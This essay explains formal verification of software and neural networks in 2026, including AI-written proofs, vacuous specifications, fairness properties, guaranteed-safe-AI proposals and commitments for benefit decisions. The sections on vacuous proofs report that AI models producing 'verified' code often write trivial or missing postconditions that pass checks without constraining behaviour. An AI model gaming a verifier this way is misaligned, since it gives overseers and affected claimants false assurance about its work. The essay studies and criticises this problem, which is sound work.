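The proof covers all of these inputs, while fuzzing can try only a tiny share of them. The number of possible files just under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, whose kernel checked them, and the project took a few weeks. Nobody had to invent a specification for each library, because the existing tests implied one.

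The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors. This removes the compiler from the trusted base, since any bug it introduced would be in the code that Claude had to prove safe. The trusted base instead includes a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. In this model, the program runs as a single thread, contains all its library code in one file, and has a fixed amount of memory.

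OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug, in the widely used XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data.

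The guarantee covers only the listed entry points, so a library may still crash when another program calls it differently. The model leaves out multithreading, dynamic linking (loading library code when the program starts) and misbehaving hardware. If Claude had to patch a library before it could prove the property, the guarantee applies only to the patched version. Anthropic invited outsiders to check the work and said it was publishing the proofs for code that needed no changes, the specifications that Claude could not prove, and the trusted components that had not been public.

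Most servers and office computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a machine-checked proof of how a complete x86 program behaves as a Linux process. He believes it is the first such proof published. The two security companies behind it also combined AI models with expert guidance, and are now trying to scale the method.

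For a benefits agency, the bigger limit is that the proof only rules out crashes. The program that pays nothing to a claimant who earned exactly 200 dollars never crashes, so it would pass. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses "logic bug" for this kind of error, where software conflicts with the implicit rules for how it should work. Such bugs rarely cause a failure that an automated tool can recognise. For a no-crash proof to expose this one, the agency would have to add an assertion to the test, for example that a higher income never brings a higher payment.

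The Anthropic project also included two proofs that software produces correct results. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved in Verus that the interpreter matches a formal description of how CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, behaves. Python has no official formal definition, so the description had to be checked by experiment. The new interpreter and CPython agreed on 99.95 percent of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. According to OpenNET, the remaining programs, about 850, were all known edge cases.

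### A Lean copy of Python

In November 2026, a separate project applied the same idea to CPython. Andrews and Zhang (*Formalizing CPython*, 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite CPython's functions in Lean in four steps.

1. An agent copies a function line by line, including its error messages and the way its numbers wrap around when they get too large.
2. The agent runs the copy and the real Python on at least 50,000 tricky inputs. If they ever disagree, the copy is wrong.
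3. It states something that should always be true of the function and proves it, or proves that it is false.
4. A second agent, which did not write the copy, compares it with the original and tries to break it.

By then 4,071 functions, about 16 percent of CPython, had passed all four steps. The Lean code came to 613,318 lines, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The work also produced 418 bug reports about Python. Most were minor, but about 55 describe ways that ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

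The second step is necessary because a Lean proof applies only to the Lean copy of the code. For example, in the Lean copy of Python's fast encoder for JSON, a common data-exchange format, requests for memory always succeed. Lean accepted a proof that relied on this, but the proven statement was false of the real encoder. Andrews and Zhang caught this and several similar errors by testing each accepted statement against real Python.

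Engineers at Category Labs, a company that builds blockchain software, went beyond testing. The company's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* explains that they first proved properties of a model of their balance checks, and later proved that the actual C++ function is equivalent to the model. They started from a design document, before anyone had written the code, and found the first bug within weeks. A benefits agency could do the same with a draft rule, while the rule is still easy to change.

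Andrews and Zhang had the most difficulty getting proofs that meant something. They first asked the agents to copy every function and prove at least one thing about each. All the proofs were valid, but fewer than half of the functions passed a separate review, and in one file only 21 percent did. A typical theorem was that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is also true of a function that always crashes. The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could also pass each proof. In one large file, the first review accepted none of 142 functions, and the fifth accepted 135.

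### Vacuous proofs

Here is a benefit program with the same defect:

```
method Benefit(x: real) returns (b: real)
  requires x >= 0.0
  ensures  0.0 <= b <= 500.0
{
  b := 0.0;
}
```

A program that always returns zero pays nobody anything, but Dafny accepts it at once because the contract only requires a payment between 0 and 500. The proof is valid for every income. The contract doesn't require a model to write anything more complicated, and a model instructed to produce verified code may well write such a contract itself because it is easy to prove.

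A proof is just as empty if its precondition is impossible. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a tool that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict one another. The researchers built the tool after they were nearly misled by a formal theorem about the zeros of certain mathematical functions. An automatic translation of the formal statement back into English had looked faithful, but two of the statement's assumptions could not both be true. The same test would catch a contract that applied only to claimants who are both under 18 and over 21.

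A specification can also be vacuous because its terms match nothing in the data. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examined 113 formal clauses that restrict who may see which records and found that 12 applied to no possible request. One restricted "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the system were unregistered. Other clauses used everyday names instead of the system's own. In a benefit program, an exception for "hospital patients" would do nothing if the database called them "inpatients", yet every proof about it would succeed. The researchers now require each clause to cover at least one request. For a statute, failing this check should produce a warning rather than a rejection, since a lawful exception may have no claimants yet.

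A proof can include a trivially true statement without being empty. A critique of one Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis argued that the theorem was void because one of its components was trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) confirms that the component is trivial but rejects the claim that this voids the theorem. A theorem keeps its full strength if one of its assumptions is always true, though an assumption that is always false would make it empty. In a contract, it is therefore a good sign if every input meets the precondition, but a postcondition that every output meets does not constrain what the program produces.

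### How often "verified" code has a useful specification

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much a verifier's approval reveals about AI-written code. They separate three ways in which it can fall short, which they call surfaces:

- Surface A: the verifier rejects the proof.
- Surface B: the verifier accepts it, but the proved statement does not refer to the specification.
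- Surface C: the statement refers to the specification, but the specification does not capture what the user wanted.

To measure the second, they built a quick automatic check that requires at least one of a method's "ensures" clauses to mention something defined in the separate specification file. They then had Claude Opus 4.7 run a technique that other researchers published in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny code and the tool converts it to Python. The model made ten attempts at each of 1,447 simple problems from three benchmarks. The last two columns are shares of the programs that Dafny accepted.

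| Benchmark | Attempts | Accepted by Dafny | Has any postcondition | Postcondition refers to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten "verified" programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked that they were well formed and would terminate, but not that they gave the right answer. The likely cause is the example in the prompt, which has no postcondition either. It lists test cases that Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and his co-authors blame the practice of summarising the method with a single verification rate, not the method itself, which did what its designers intended.

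The last column probably exaggerates the problem. A method that doubles a number x and guarantees that the result equals 2x has a complete postcondition, but it would fail the automatic check because it mentions nothing from the specification file. The middle column is more reliable because a program without a postcondition cannot have a proof that its output is correct.

For the third surface, the researchers used their own system, VCG, in which seven AI agents divide up the work and every verified component has to pass the same automatic check. They ran hidden tests on the programs in which every component had a valid proof. Of these, 124 of 1,080 (11.5 percent) failed on a set of basic Rust problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) failed on the LeetCode part of VeriContest. Weak specifications are the most obvious explanation for the failures, but faults in the translation to Rust or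 in the tests could also cause them, and the researchers did not sort the failures by cause.

Only 535 of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests also passed a check of their specifications. A tool called Post2Exe turned each postcondition into a small program that checks answers, then tested whether that program accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. The check also compared each precondition with the correct one. The other 781 programs gave the right answers in the hidden tests but had weak specifications. If someone later introduces an error that a weak specification allows, the verifier will still approve the program.

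All these results come from one model, Opus 4.7. A newer model might write better postconditions, and a better prompt would almost certainly help. But whichever model is used, a verification rate means little without some measure of the specification's quality.

### Measuring the quality of a specification

Researchers use the term "intent formalization" for turning what a person wants into a formal statement, such as when translating a statute. Shuvendu Lahiri has described it as a grand challenge and, according to *AfterVibe* (2026), proposes judging specifications against concrete examples of inputs and outputs. A good specification accepts every right answer and rejects the wrong ones. One way to measure how well it rejects wrong answers is to deliberately alter a correct program and count how many of the altered versions the specification rejects.

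| Altered benefit program | "The payment is between 0 and 500" | "A higher income never brings a higher payment" | b = pay(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays 0 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Pays nothing at exactly 200 dollars | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Uses an allowance of 300 dollars | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Can go below zero when income exceeds 1,200 | rejects | accepts | rejects |

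Each of the two general properties catches one of the four errors. Two worked cases, that a claimant with no income gets 500 dollars and one who earned 1,000 gets 100, catch the program that always pays zero and the one with the wrong allowance. Together the four statements reject every altered version, though none of them contains the formula. The worked cases are also easier for a lawyer to check than a formula. But the four statements still leave gaps. A program that pays a flat 100 dollars to anyone who earned between 600 and 1,000 would satisfy all of them, and a claimant who earned 600 would lose 200 dollars.

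The exact formula has no such gaps, but a perfect score in the last column does not show that the formula is right. A specification that wrongly used an allowance of 300 dollars would reject every altered version of its own program just as reliably. The worked case would expose the mistake, because under that specification a claimant who earned 1,000 dollars would get 150 dollars. A lawyer has to calculate that case from the statute, since a case generated from the specification would contain the same mistake.

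Deriving a specification from existing code has a similar problem, because the specification describes what the code does rather than what it should do. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes a Rocq program and automatically generates the theorem that a correct Lean translation must satisfy. This works well for translation, which is meant to preserve behaviour. *AfterVibe* counts a plain-language specification as correct if a model can use it to regenerate equivalent code. But an agency that applied either method to the Robodebt software would get an accurate specification of income averaging.

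AI models could also judge the specifications. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which models repair real software and prove the repair correct, uses a panel of AI auditors for this and treats their verdicts as evidence rather than proof. *AfterVibe* cites a study in which running specifications on examples caught errors that an AI judge had missed, which is a good reason to run the examples first. An AI reviewer is still useful for suggesting altered programs, as in the CPython project, because a computer can then test whether the specification rejects them.

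### The debate over mainstream verification

In December 2025, Kleppmann forecast that AI would make formal verification mainstream. His argument is mainly economic. If proofs become far cheaper, people can verify much more software, and they have more reason to, because AI is writing code faster than people can review it. He would prefer AI-written code with a proof to code written by hand "with all its artisanal bugs". Kleppmann also expected writing the specification to become the hard part, though he thought it would be much quicker than writing a proof.

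Less than a year later, Keles (2026) conceded in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the forecast had come true. In 2025 he had argued that software should be tested as well as verified. As evidence of the change, he cites the growing number of start-ups, the interest among well-known developers, and projects such as Anthropic's, which he puts at a billion lines of Rocq. (OpenNET's figure of 180 million fits better with its estimate of 600,000 lines for one program.) This shows that verification has become popular among people who build software tools, but it is weak evidence that verification is spreading to ordinary software, let alone to the systems that calculate benefits.

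Keles is optimistic about the technology but not reassured to hear that a system is formally verified, because people use the term to mean many different things and such systems still have bugs. Two cases support his caution. Symbolic Software (2026) examined libcrux, a verified cryptography library, after its makers wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. It reported three bugs, two in the mathematical specification and one in a proof that the documentation described as complete. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the makers, so it had a motive to look hard. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes reports fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow. The bug was outside the proof, in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

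Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, distinguish finding bugs from establishing correctness. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, so they have an interest in the continued need for experts. Their example is a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. He had asked Opus 5.5 to formalise one of Anthropic's own software packages, and a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus call this good news, since a bug is real however Opus found it. But they argue that such a run cannot yet establish that the code is correct, because Opus also chose what to prove and which assumptions to make. In their view, the bottleneck is now in specifications, models and assumptions.

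Both sides agree that proofs now take little work and that specifications matter. They differ on how much work the specification still takes, which seems to depend on where it comes from. Anthropic and Theorem could prove 239 statements in a few weeks because all of them were versions of one property, and existing tests supplied the details. Compression software has a published standard, but CPython had no such document, and Andrews and Zhang needed up to nine rounds of review for a single file. VCG's agents had to work out the specification from an informal description, and most of their working programs ended up with a specification that failed the checks.

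A benefit rule is closer to these harder cases. An agency can get the no-crash property with almost no effort, and should want it, but it would not have helped anyone who received a Robodebt letter. Claimants need the property b = pay(x), and someone has to derive the function pay from the statute. Kleppmann is probably right that writing this definition takes less time than writing the proof used to. For the invented benefit, the definition is one line once the agency has decided what counts as income and how to round.

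Benchmarks mostly count accepted proofs, so their success rates cannot settle how much protection all this gives. It would be more informative to collect the errors that people find in verified programs after release, and record whether each came from the proof, the specification, the model or the software around it. An agency could also have one team build its calculator with AI-written proofs and another build it with ordinary tests, at the same cost. Lawyers who had seen neither program would work out a random sample of claims by hand, and the agency could count how many claimants each program would have paid the wrong amount.

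## Decision rules learned from data

An agency can derive the function `pay` from a statute. Lenders predicting which applicants will repay and tax offices choosing which returns to audit have no such statute, so they usually collect past cases and have a program fit a decision rule to them.

### Correct code, unknown rule

A neural network is a formula built from many simple units. In the most common kind, each unit adds up its inputs with different weights and replaces a negative total with zero. This last operation is called ReLU, and ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The benefit rule happens to be a very small network of this type:

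pay(x) = 500 − 0.5·ReLU(x − 200) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 1200)

For an income of 1,000 dollars, the first ReLU gives 800 and the second gives 0, so the payment is 100, as before. With 300 and 1,300 in place of 200 and 1,200, the network overpays claimants just as the program with the mistyped allowance did. The code that multiplies and adds is the same for both networks, so a proof that it does arithmetic correctly holds for both. Only the numbers distinguish the right rule from the wrong one, and in a learned rule nobody chose them individually.

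A training program chooses a neural network's weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce errors on past cases. One could prove that the program makes every adjustment correctly. But if the past cases were the debts that Robodebt raised, a correctly trained network would imitate income averaging. Cryptographic methods like those in Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues' *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) can show that a lender ran an approved model, but not that the model should have been approved.

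There is often no correct formula to check a prediction against. Suppose the benefits agency also makes small emergency loans, and a network scores each application for the likelihood of repayment. If two applicants fill in the form identically and only one repays, no function of the form can be right about both. The agency also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. SEBoK's *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, from an online handbook of systems engineering, notes that formal specification has proved difficult for tasks that are hard to formalise. Engineers even have to decide whether a requirement is all-or-nothing or can be partly met.

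### Properties that need no right answer

One can still specify how the network's answers to different applications should relate to each other. Let f(x) be the score of application x, and suppose the agency lends whenever f(x) reaches a fixed threshold.

| Property | Two applications x and x′ | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Identical, except that x′ has a higher income | f(x′) ≥ f(x) |
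| Stability | Every figure in x′ is within a small margin of the figure in x | The same decision |
| Equal treatment | Identical, except for a protected attribute such as sex or race | The same decision |

All three properties compare two runs of one network. A verifier can check them by treating two copies of the network as a single larger one. The standard language for such specifications could not express these properties until its designers released a new version in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

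Training does not reliably produce monotonicity. One set of problems in that competition tested whether networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions had 50 monotonicity properties, and four tools showed that all 50 were false. Developers had trained the original collision networks to imitate a large table of manoeuvres, so there was no particular reason for them to be monotonic. A lender who wants monotonicity has to build it in or check for it.

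A decision rule cannot be stable for every possible application. If the figures on the form can vary smoothly, a series of tiny changes can turn an approved application into a refused one, and the decision has to change at some step. The specification therefore names particular cases. For example, it might require that Ana's result stay the same if her income is off by up to ten dollars either way. A proof of this does not cover other applicants, such as Ben.

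### Why equal treatment misses proxies

A proxy is permitted information that partly reveals a protected attribute. Suppose 80 percent of applicants from group A live north of a river and 80 percent of those from group B live south of it. The agency's network approves everyone from the south and refuses everyone from the north.

This rule passes the equal-treatment test because changing an applicant's group but not her address leaves the decision the same. Yet the agency approves 20 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B. The agency could have guaranteed equal treatment without any proof by deleting the question about group membership from the form, which suggests that the property is a weak requirement.

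The test can also be too strict. Many fairness studies use records from the 1994 US census, in which people appear as "husband" or "wife". A verifier that changes only the sex in a husband's record creates a female husband, which hardly ever occurs in the data. If the network's decision changes, the verifier has found a violation that affects almost nobody.

A stricter definition is based on what would have happened if the applicant had belonged to the other group and her address and work history had changed accordingly. Applying it requires a causal model of how group membership affects people's lives. Dwork and Ilvento's measure of how far two people differ in relevant ways could also treat a northern and a southern applicant as alike. In either case, someone has to decide which differences are legitimate, and the verifier can only check the rule against that decision.

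### Group fairness and the assumed population

Another approach is to compare approval rates directly. US employment guidelines, for example, generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The river rule's ratio is 20 divided by 80, or 0.25, which is far below that threshold.

Now suppose that people move, until half of each group lives on each side of the river. The same program approves 50 percent of both groups and passes. The approval rate for group A is

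P(approved | A) = Σ P(t | A) · d(t)

where t runs over the types of application, and d(t) is 1 if the program approves that type and 0 if it does not. The program determines d(t), but P(t | A) describes who applies. A proof of group fairness therefore has to assume a population. If the agency opens an office in a new city, the old proof remains valid for the old population, which is of little use to the new applicants.

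### Definitions that conflict

Comparing approval rates takes no account of who repays. Several other definitions do, and they can contradict one another. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 40 |
| Approved and would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved but would not repay | 10 | 5 |

The agency is fair by two measures. In each group, six out of seven people it approves repay their loans, and it approves 75 percent of the people who would repay. But it approves 10 of the 20 people in group A who would not repay, and only 5 of the 60 in group B. Someone who would default is therefore six times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

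Adjusting the threshold cannot remove the conflict. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, v the share of approved applicants who repay, and s the share of repayers whom the agency approves. Per applicant, the agency makes p·s good loans. Since these are a share v of all its loans, it makes p·s·(1 − v)/v bad ones. Dividing by the share who would not repay gives the approval rate among them:

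[p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − v) / v] · s

For group A this is 4 × 1/6 × 0.75 = 0.5, and for group B it is 2/3 × 1/6 × 0.75 ≈ 0.08. If v and s are the same for both groups but p differs, the result must differ too, unless the agency never lends to anyone who would default or never lends to anyone who would repay.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, in work on software that predicts reoffending. The year before, the news organisation ProPublica had reported on COMPAS, a program of this kind used in US courts. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled about 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Its maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed. A verifier can check whichever definition of fairness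 a legislature or court chooses, but cannot make that choice itself.

### Bounding what a network can output

To prove that a network's output never exceeds some limit, a verifier computes a range that the output cannot leave. Take the small network

f = 2·ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a + b)

where a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the specification is f ≤ 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each part.

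1. a − b lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 1, and twice that is at most 2.
2. a + b lies between 0 and 2, so ReLU(a + b) is at least 0.
3. Therefore f is at most 2 − 0 = 2.

The bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because interval arithmetic treats the two terms separately and ignores that both depend on a. The first term is 2 only when a is 1, and the second is 0 only when a is 0, so they can't take these values at the same time.

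Splitting the range of a at 0.5 recovers part of it:

| Range of a | Highest a − b | Lowest a + b | Bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Every possible a falls in one of the two halves, and f is at most 1.5 in both, so the specification holds.

In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier first computes a bound for the whole range of inputs. If the bound is too loose, it splits the range and repeats the process on each piece until it has proved the specification on every piece, found an input that violates it, or run out of time. Verifiers usually search for a violation first, because a single violating input disproves the specification. If the specification had been f ≤ 0.9, trying a = 1 and b = 0 would have disproved it, since f is then 1.

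The value of f never exceeds 1, but splitting the range of a cannot prove this. If the last piece runs from 1 − w to 1, its bound is 2 − (1 − w) = 1 + w, which is above 1 for any positive w. Splitting on the state of the first ReLU does prove it. If a ≥ b, then f = 2(a − b) − (a + b) = a − 3b, which is at most 1. If a < b, the first ReLU is 0, and f cannot be positive.

The best current tools also replace the intervals with straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, so the first term of f is at most a − b + 1. The second is a + b, because a + b is never negative. Subtracting gives f ≤ 1 − 2b, which is at most 1. This method needs no splitting because it keeps a in the formula until the subtraction, where it cancels.

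Verifying larger networks still requires splitting the problem into cases, and each unit whose state is uncertain can double the number of cases, so thirty such units could produce about a billion. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

The competition measures how far these methods go in practice. In July 2026, 13 tools attempted 3,373 problems in the main track, on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters (the fitted numbers). The year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, or 94 percent, by proving the property or finding a violation. These are some of its results:

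| Network | Parameters | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGGNet-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every problem on the largest network but only 62 percent of those on transformers with about 70,000 parameters. Some of the problems on the largest network allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, the largest of which have thousands of times more parameters than VGGNet-16. Another entrant, ACT, is listed as proving all 200 transformer properties. That result deserves some caution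 because the people who wrote the problems had removed nearly all the cases with known violations, so a faulty verifier that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, which suggests that the need for expertise in writing verifiers is no longer much of a barrier.

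A network that scores loan applications from 30 or so figures would be close in size to the sentence classifiers, so size should not prevent an agency from verifying it. But the sentence classifiers often violated their specifications. For each sentence, researchers had generated rewordings, turned them into lists of 30 numbers, and drawn the smallest box containing those lists. The network was supposed to classify every point in the box the same way. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. Some of the violations may be harmless, since a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. Verifying the loan network could produce similar false alarms, such as a violation involving a 19-year-old applicant who has worked for 30 years. The agency should exclude impossible applicants in the specification and check that it has not excluded real ones.

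Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this seems to reduce their accuracy. One image classifier in the competition classified 83.5 percent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that its answer was correct and stable for 66 percent. A version trained to withstand changes four times as large classified only about 57 percent correctly. Even with such training, Ladner and colleagues report that about 5 percent of 60,000 checks exceeded a limit of 1,000 seconds.

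The verifiers can also be wrong. One tool had 94 results marked incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and even the winner had one. Most verifiers assume exact real numbers, but the network runs on rounded ones, so the actual machine may give a different result in a case very near the limit. They also generally don't produce a proof that a small program could check. The organisers want to require such proofs eventually, which would give an agency much better grounds for trusting a supplier's result.

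### Verifying a fairness property

Checking equal treatment is an ordinary problem for a neural network verifier, and one such verifier, NNV, has a fairness extension called FairNNV. Group fairness is harder to check because the verifier has to bound a probability. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) built one of the first tools for this, FairSquare. The user supplies the decision program and a population model, which gives the probability of each combination of characteristics.

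FairSquare then searches for boxes of inputs in which the program approves every input or refuses every input. The total probability of the approved boxes is a lower limit on the approval rate, and one minus the total probability of the refused boxes is an upper limit. The two limits get closer as FairSquare finds more boxes. If the limits are 30 and 34 percent for women and 35 and 37 percent for men, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is at least 30/37, or 0.81. That satisfies the four-fifths rule, so FairSquare does not need to compute the exact rates.

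The researchers trained decision trees, support vector machines and small neural networks on US census data to predict whether a person has a high income. Testing these classifiers with three population models gave 39 problems, and FairSquare settled most of them. Some classifiers passed under one population model and failed under another. The simplest model treated every characteristic as independent of the others, which ruled out proxies. If sex is unrelated to working hours or occupation, a classifier that never sees sex will treat men and women alike. A supplier who chooses the population model can therefore make a fairness proof much easier to obtain, so the agency or its regulator should choose it.

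### Limiting a model that nobody has verified

The agency could also leave the network unproved and put a small verified program between it and the applicant. Suppose the network suggests the size of each loan, and the law sets a cap:

```
method Limit(suggested: real, cap: real) returns (loan: real)
  requires 0.0 <= cap
  ensures  0.0 <= loan <= cap
  ensures  0.0 <= suggested <= cap ==> loan == suggested
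{
  if suggested < 0.0      { loan := 0.0; }
  else if suggested > cap { loan := cap; }
  else                    { loan := suggested; }
}
```

The contract places no conditions on the suggestion, so the guarantee still holds if the agency retrains the network or replaces it with a much larger one. The second postcondition rules out a program that never lends. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) similarly suggests that, in critical infrastructure, formal methods can "potentially provide guaranteed boundaries" on AI systems.

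A wrapper can also enforce some of the properties in the earlier table. To make the score monotonic in income, the program can run the network on the applicant's income and every lower whole-dollar income, keeping the rest of the form the same, and use the highest score. A higher income only adds scores to this set, so it can never lower the result, whatever network is used. With incomes up to 2,000 dollars, this takes at most 2,001 runs, which is little computation for a small network. However, the agency will make some loans that it would have refused based on the network's original score.

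For decisions that need judgement, the wrapper can restrict what the network may do alone. It might let the network approve loans but send every proposed refusal to an official, in line with the earlier specification that the system never cancels a payment without an official's finding.

A decision can satisfy all these limits and still be bad. If the cap is 500 dollars and the network suggests 500 for every southern applicant and 50 for every northern one, the limiter passes every loan, because it checks each case separately and the unfairness appears only across cases. It also relies on the income figure it receives, and it cannot enforce a limit on something nobody measures, such as whether repayments will leave a family short of food.

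A smaller problem with the code above is that Dafny's real numbers exclude "not a number", a value that actual computers produce from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Every comparison with this value is false, so an ordinary version of the program would reach its last branch and pass the value on as the loan size. The deployed limiter needs an explicit check for it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

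Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend such guarantees from an AI system's outputs to its effects on the world. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

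The guarantee can be a probability. For the emergency loans, the world model would describe how households' incomes and bills vary. The specification might be that the probability of a loan pushing a family into rent arrears is at most 0.001. The verifier would have to prove this for the network and its limiter together. Parts of the approach already exist on a small scale. *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024), from the British government research funder ARIA, refers to the neural network competition and to work on model checking for systems with random behaviour.

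Critics object mainly to the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares the proposal with the methods structural engineers use to model forces and estimate tolerances for a bridge. The proposal is far more ambitious, since its goal is very strong proofs about an AI system's effects. Engineers have good models of steel and load, but no comparable model exists of how people, markets or living organisms respond to an AI system. A proof based on a poor model is a poor guide to the system's effects in the world.

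Suppose the model's probability for any event could be wrong by as much as 0.05. Then a proof that the risk of arrears is at most 0.001 establishes only that the real risk is at most 0.051. A more rigorous proof would not lower that bound, because nearly all of it comes from the model's possible error. A small average error also gives little protection against people who game the system, because they look for the cases where the model is wrong.

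A defender of provably safe systems replied in a comment on the essay that people should design systems whose safety can be verified, instead of trying to verify existing ones. Requiring a proof with every program gets around the halting problem in the same way. The commenter added that over the next decade attackers will become much more powerful and AI systems much better at mathematics, so both the need for formal methods and the means of applying them may soon change. The commenter conceded that the transition could involve "great hardship and loss of life".

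The prediction about mathematics has held up well, as the AI-written proofs of 2026 show. The design principle is also sound where engineers control the environment, as with a door lock or a payment system that refuses any instruction without a valid proof. It helps much less with the loans, because the agency does not control the finances of the families who borrow from it, and making proofs easier to produce does not make a model of those finances more accurate. The agency would learn more about the risk of arrears by following up a random sample of borrowers, and could then use the results to set the cap that the verified limiter enforces.

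## Proving that the approved rule was applied in each case

A correct program does not help a claimant if the agency decided her case with a different one. Election officials have made similar substitutions with voting machines. In many parts of the United States, voting software must be certified before use, but Kroll and colleagues report that officials have often run newer, uncertified versions because they wanted an extra feature or a bug fix.

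"Accountable Algorithms" sets three requirements for procedural regularity. A single rule must be fixed in advance, the rule and the facts of a case must be enough to reproduce the decision, and if the decision involves chance, nobody with an interest in the result may control the random numbers. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can provide evidence that these requirements were met while facts such as incomes, and if necessary the rule, stay secret.

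### Commitments

A commitment works like a sealed envelope left in public view. To commit to a file m, the agency picks a long random number r, computes a short value Commit(m; r) and publishes it. To open the commitment later, the agency reveals m and r, and anyone can repeat the computation and compare. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, state the two properties that a commitment needs:

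- Hiding: the commitment reveals nothing about m.
- Binding: nobody can feasibly open the same commitment to a different file.

One common method feeds m and r into a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, which makes the commitment binding. The random number r makes it hiding, because if the agency published the hash of an income alone, a neighbour could hash every whole-dollar income from 0 to 2,000 and find the match.

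An agency can publish a commitment to its program in a newspaper or an official gazette, which fixes the date. If it later shows a court a different program, that program will not match the commitment. But an agency can also commit to gibberish, or refuse to reveal r. Kroll and colleagues point out that observers then know that the agency misbehaved but not how, and a court may have to assume the worst about the missing file. Zero-knowledge proofs let the public find out much earlier whether the commitments are genuine.

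### The proof for one benefit decision

Suppose a claimant earned 1,000 dollars in a fortnight and the agency pays her 100.

1. Before the fortnight begins, the agency publishes A = Commit(P; r₁), where P is its program.
2. When she files her claim, it publishes B = Commit(1000; r₂).
3. When it decides the claim, it publishes C = Commit(100; r₃).
4. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof of the following statement.

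There exist a program P, an income x, a payment y and numbers r₁, r₂ and r₃ such that A = Commit(P; r₁), B = Commit(x; r₂), C = Commit(y; r₃) and P(x) = y.

The statement contains neither her income nor her payment.

| | Sees | Can check |
|---|---|---|
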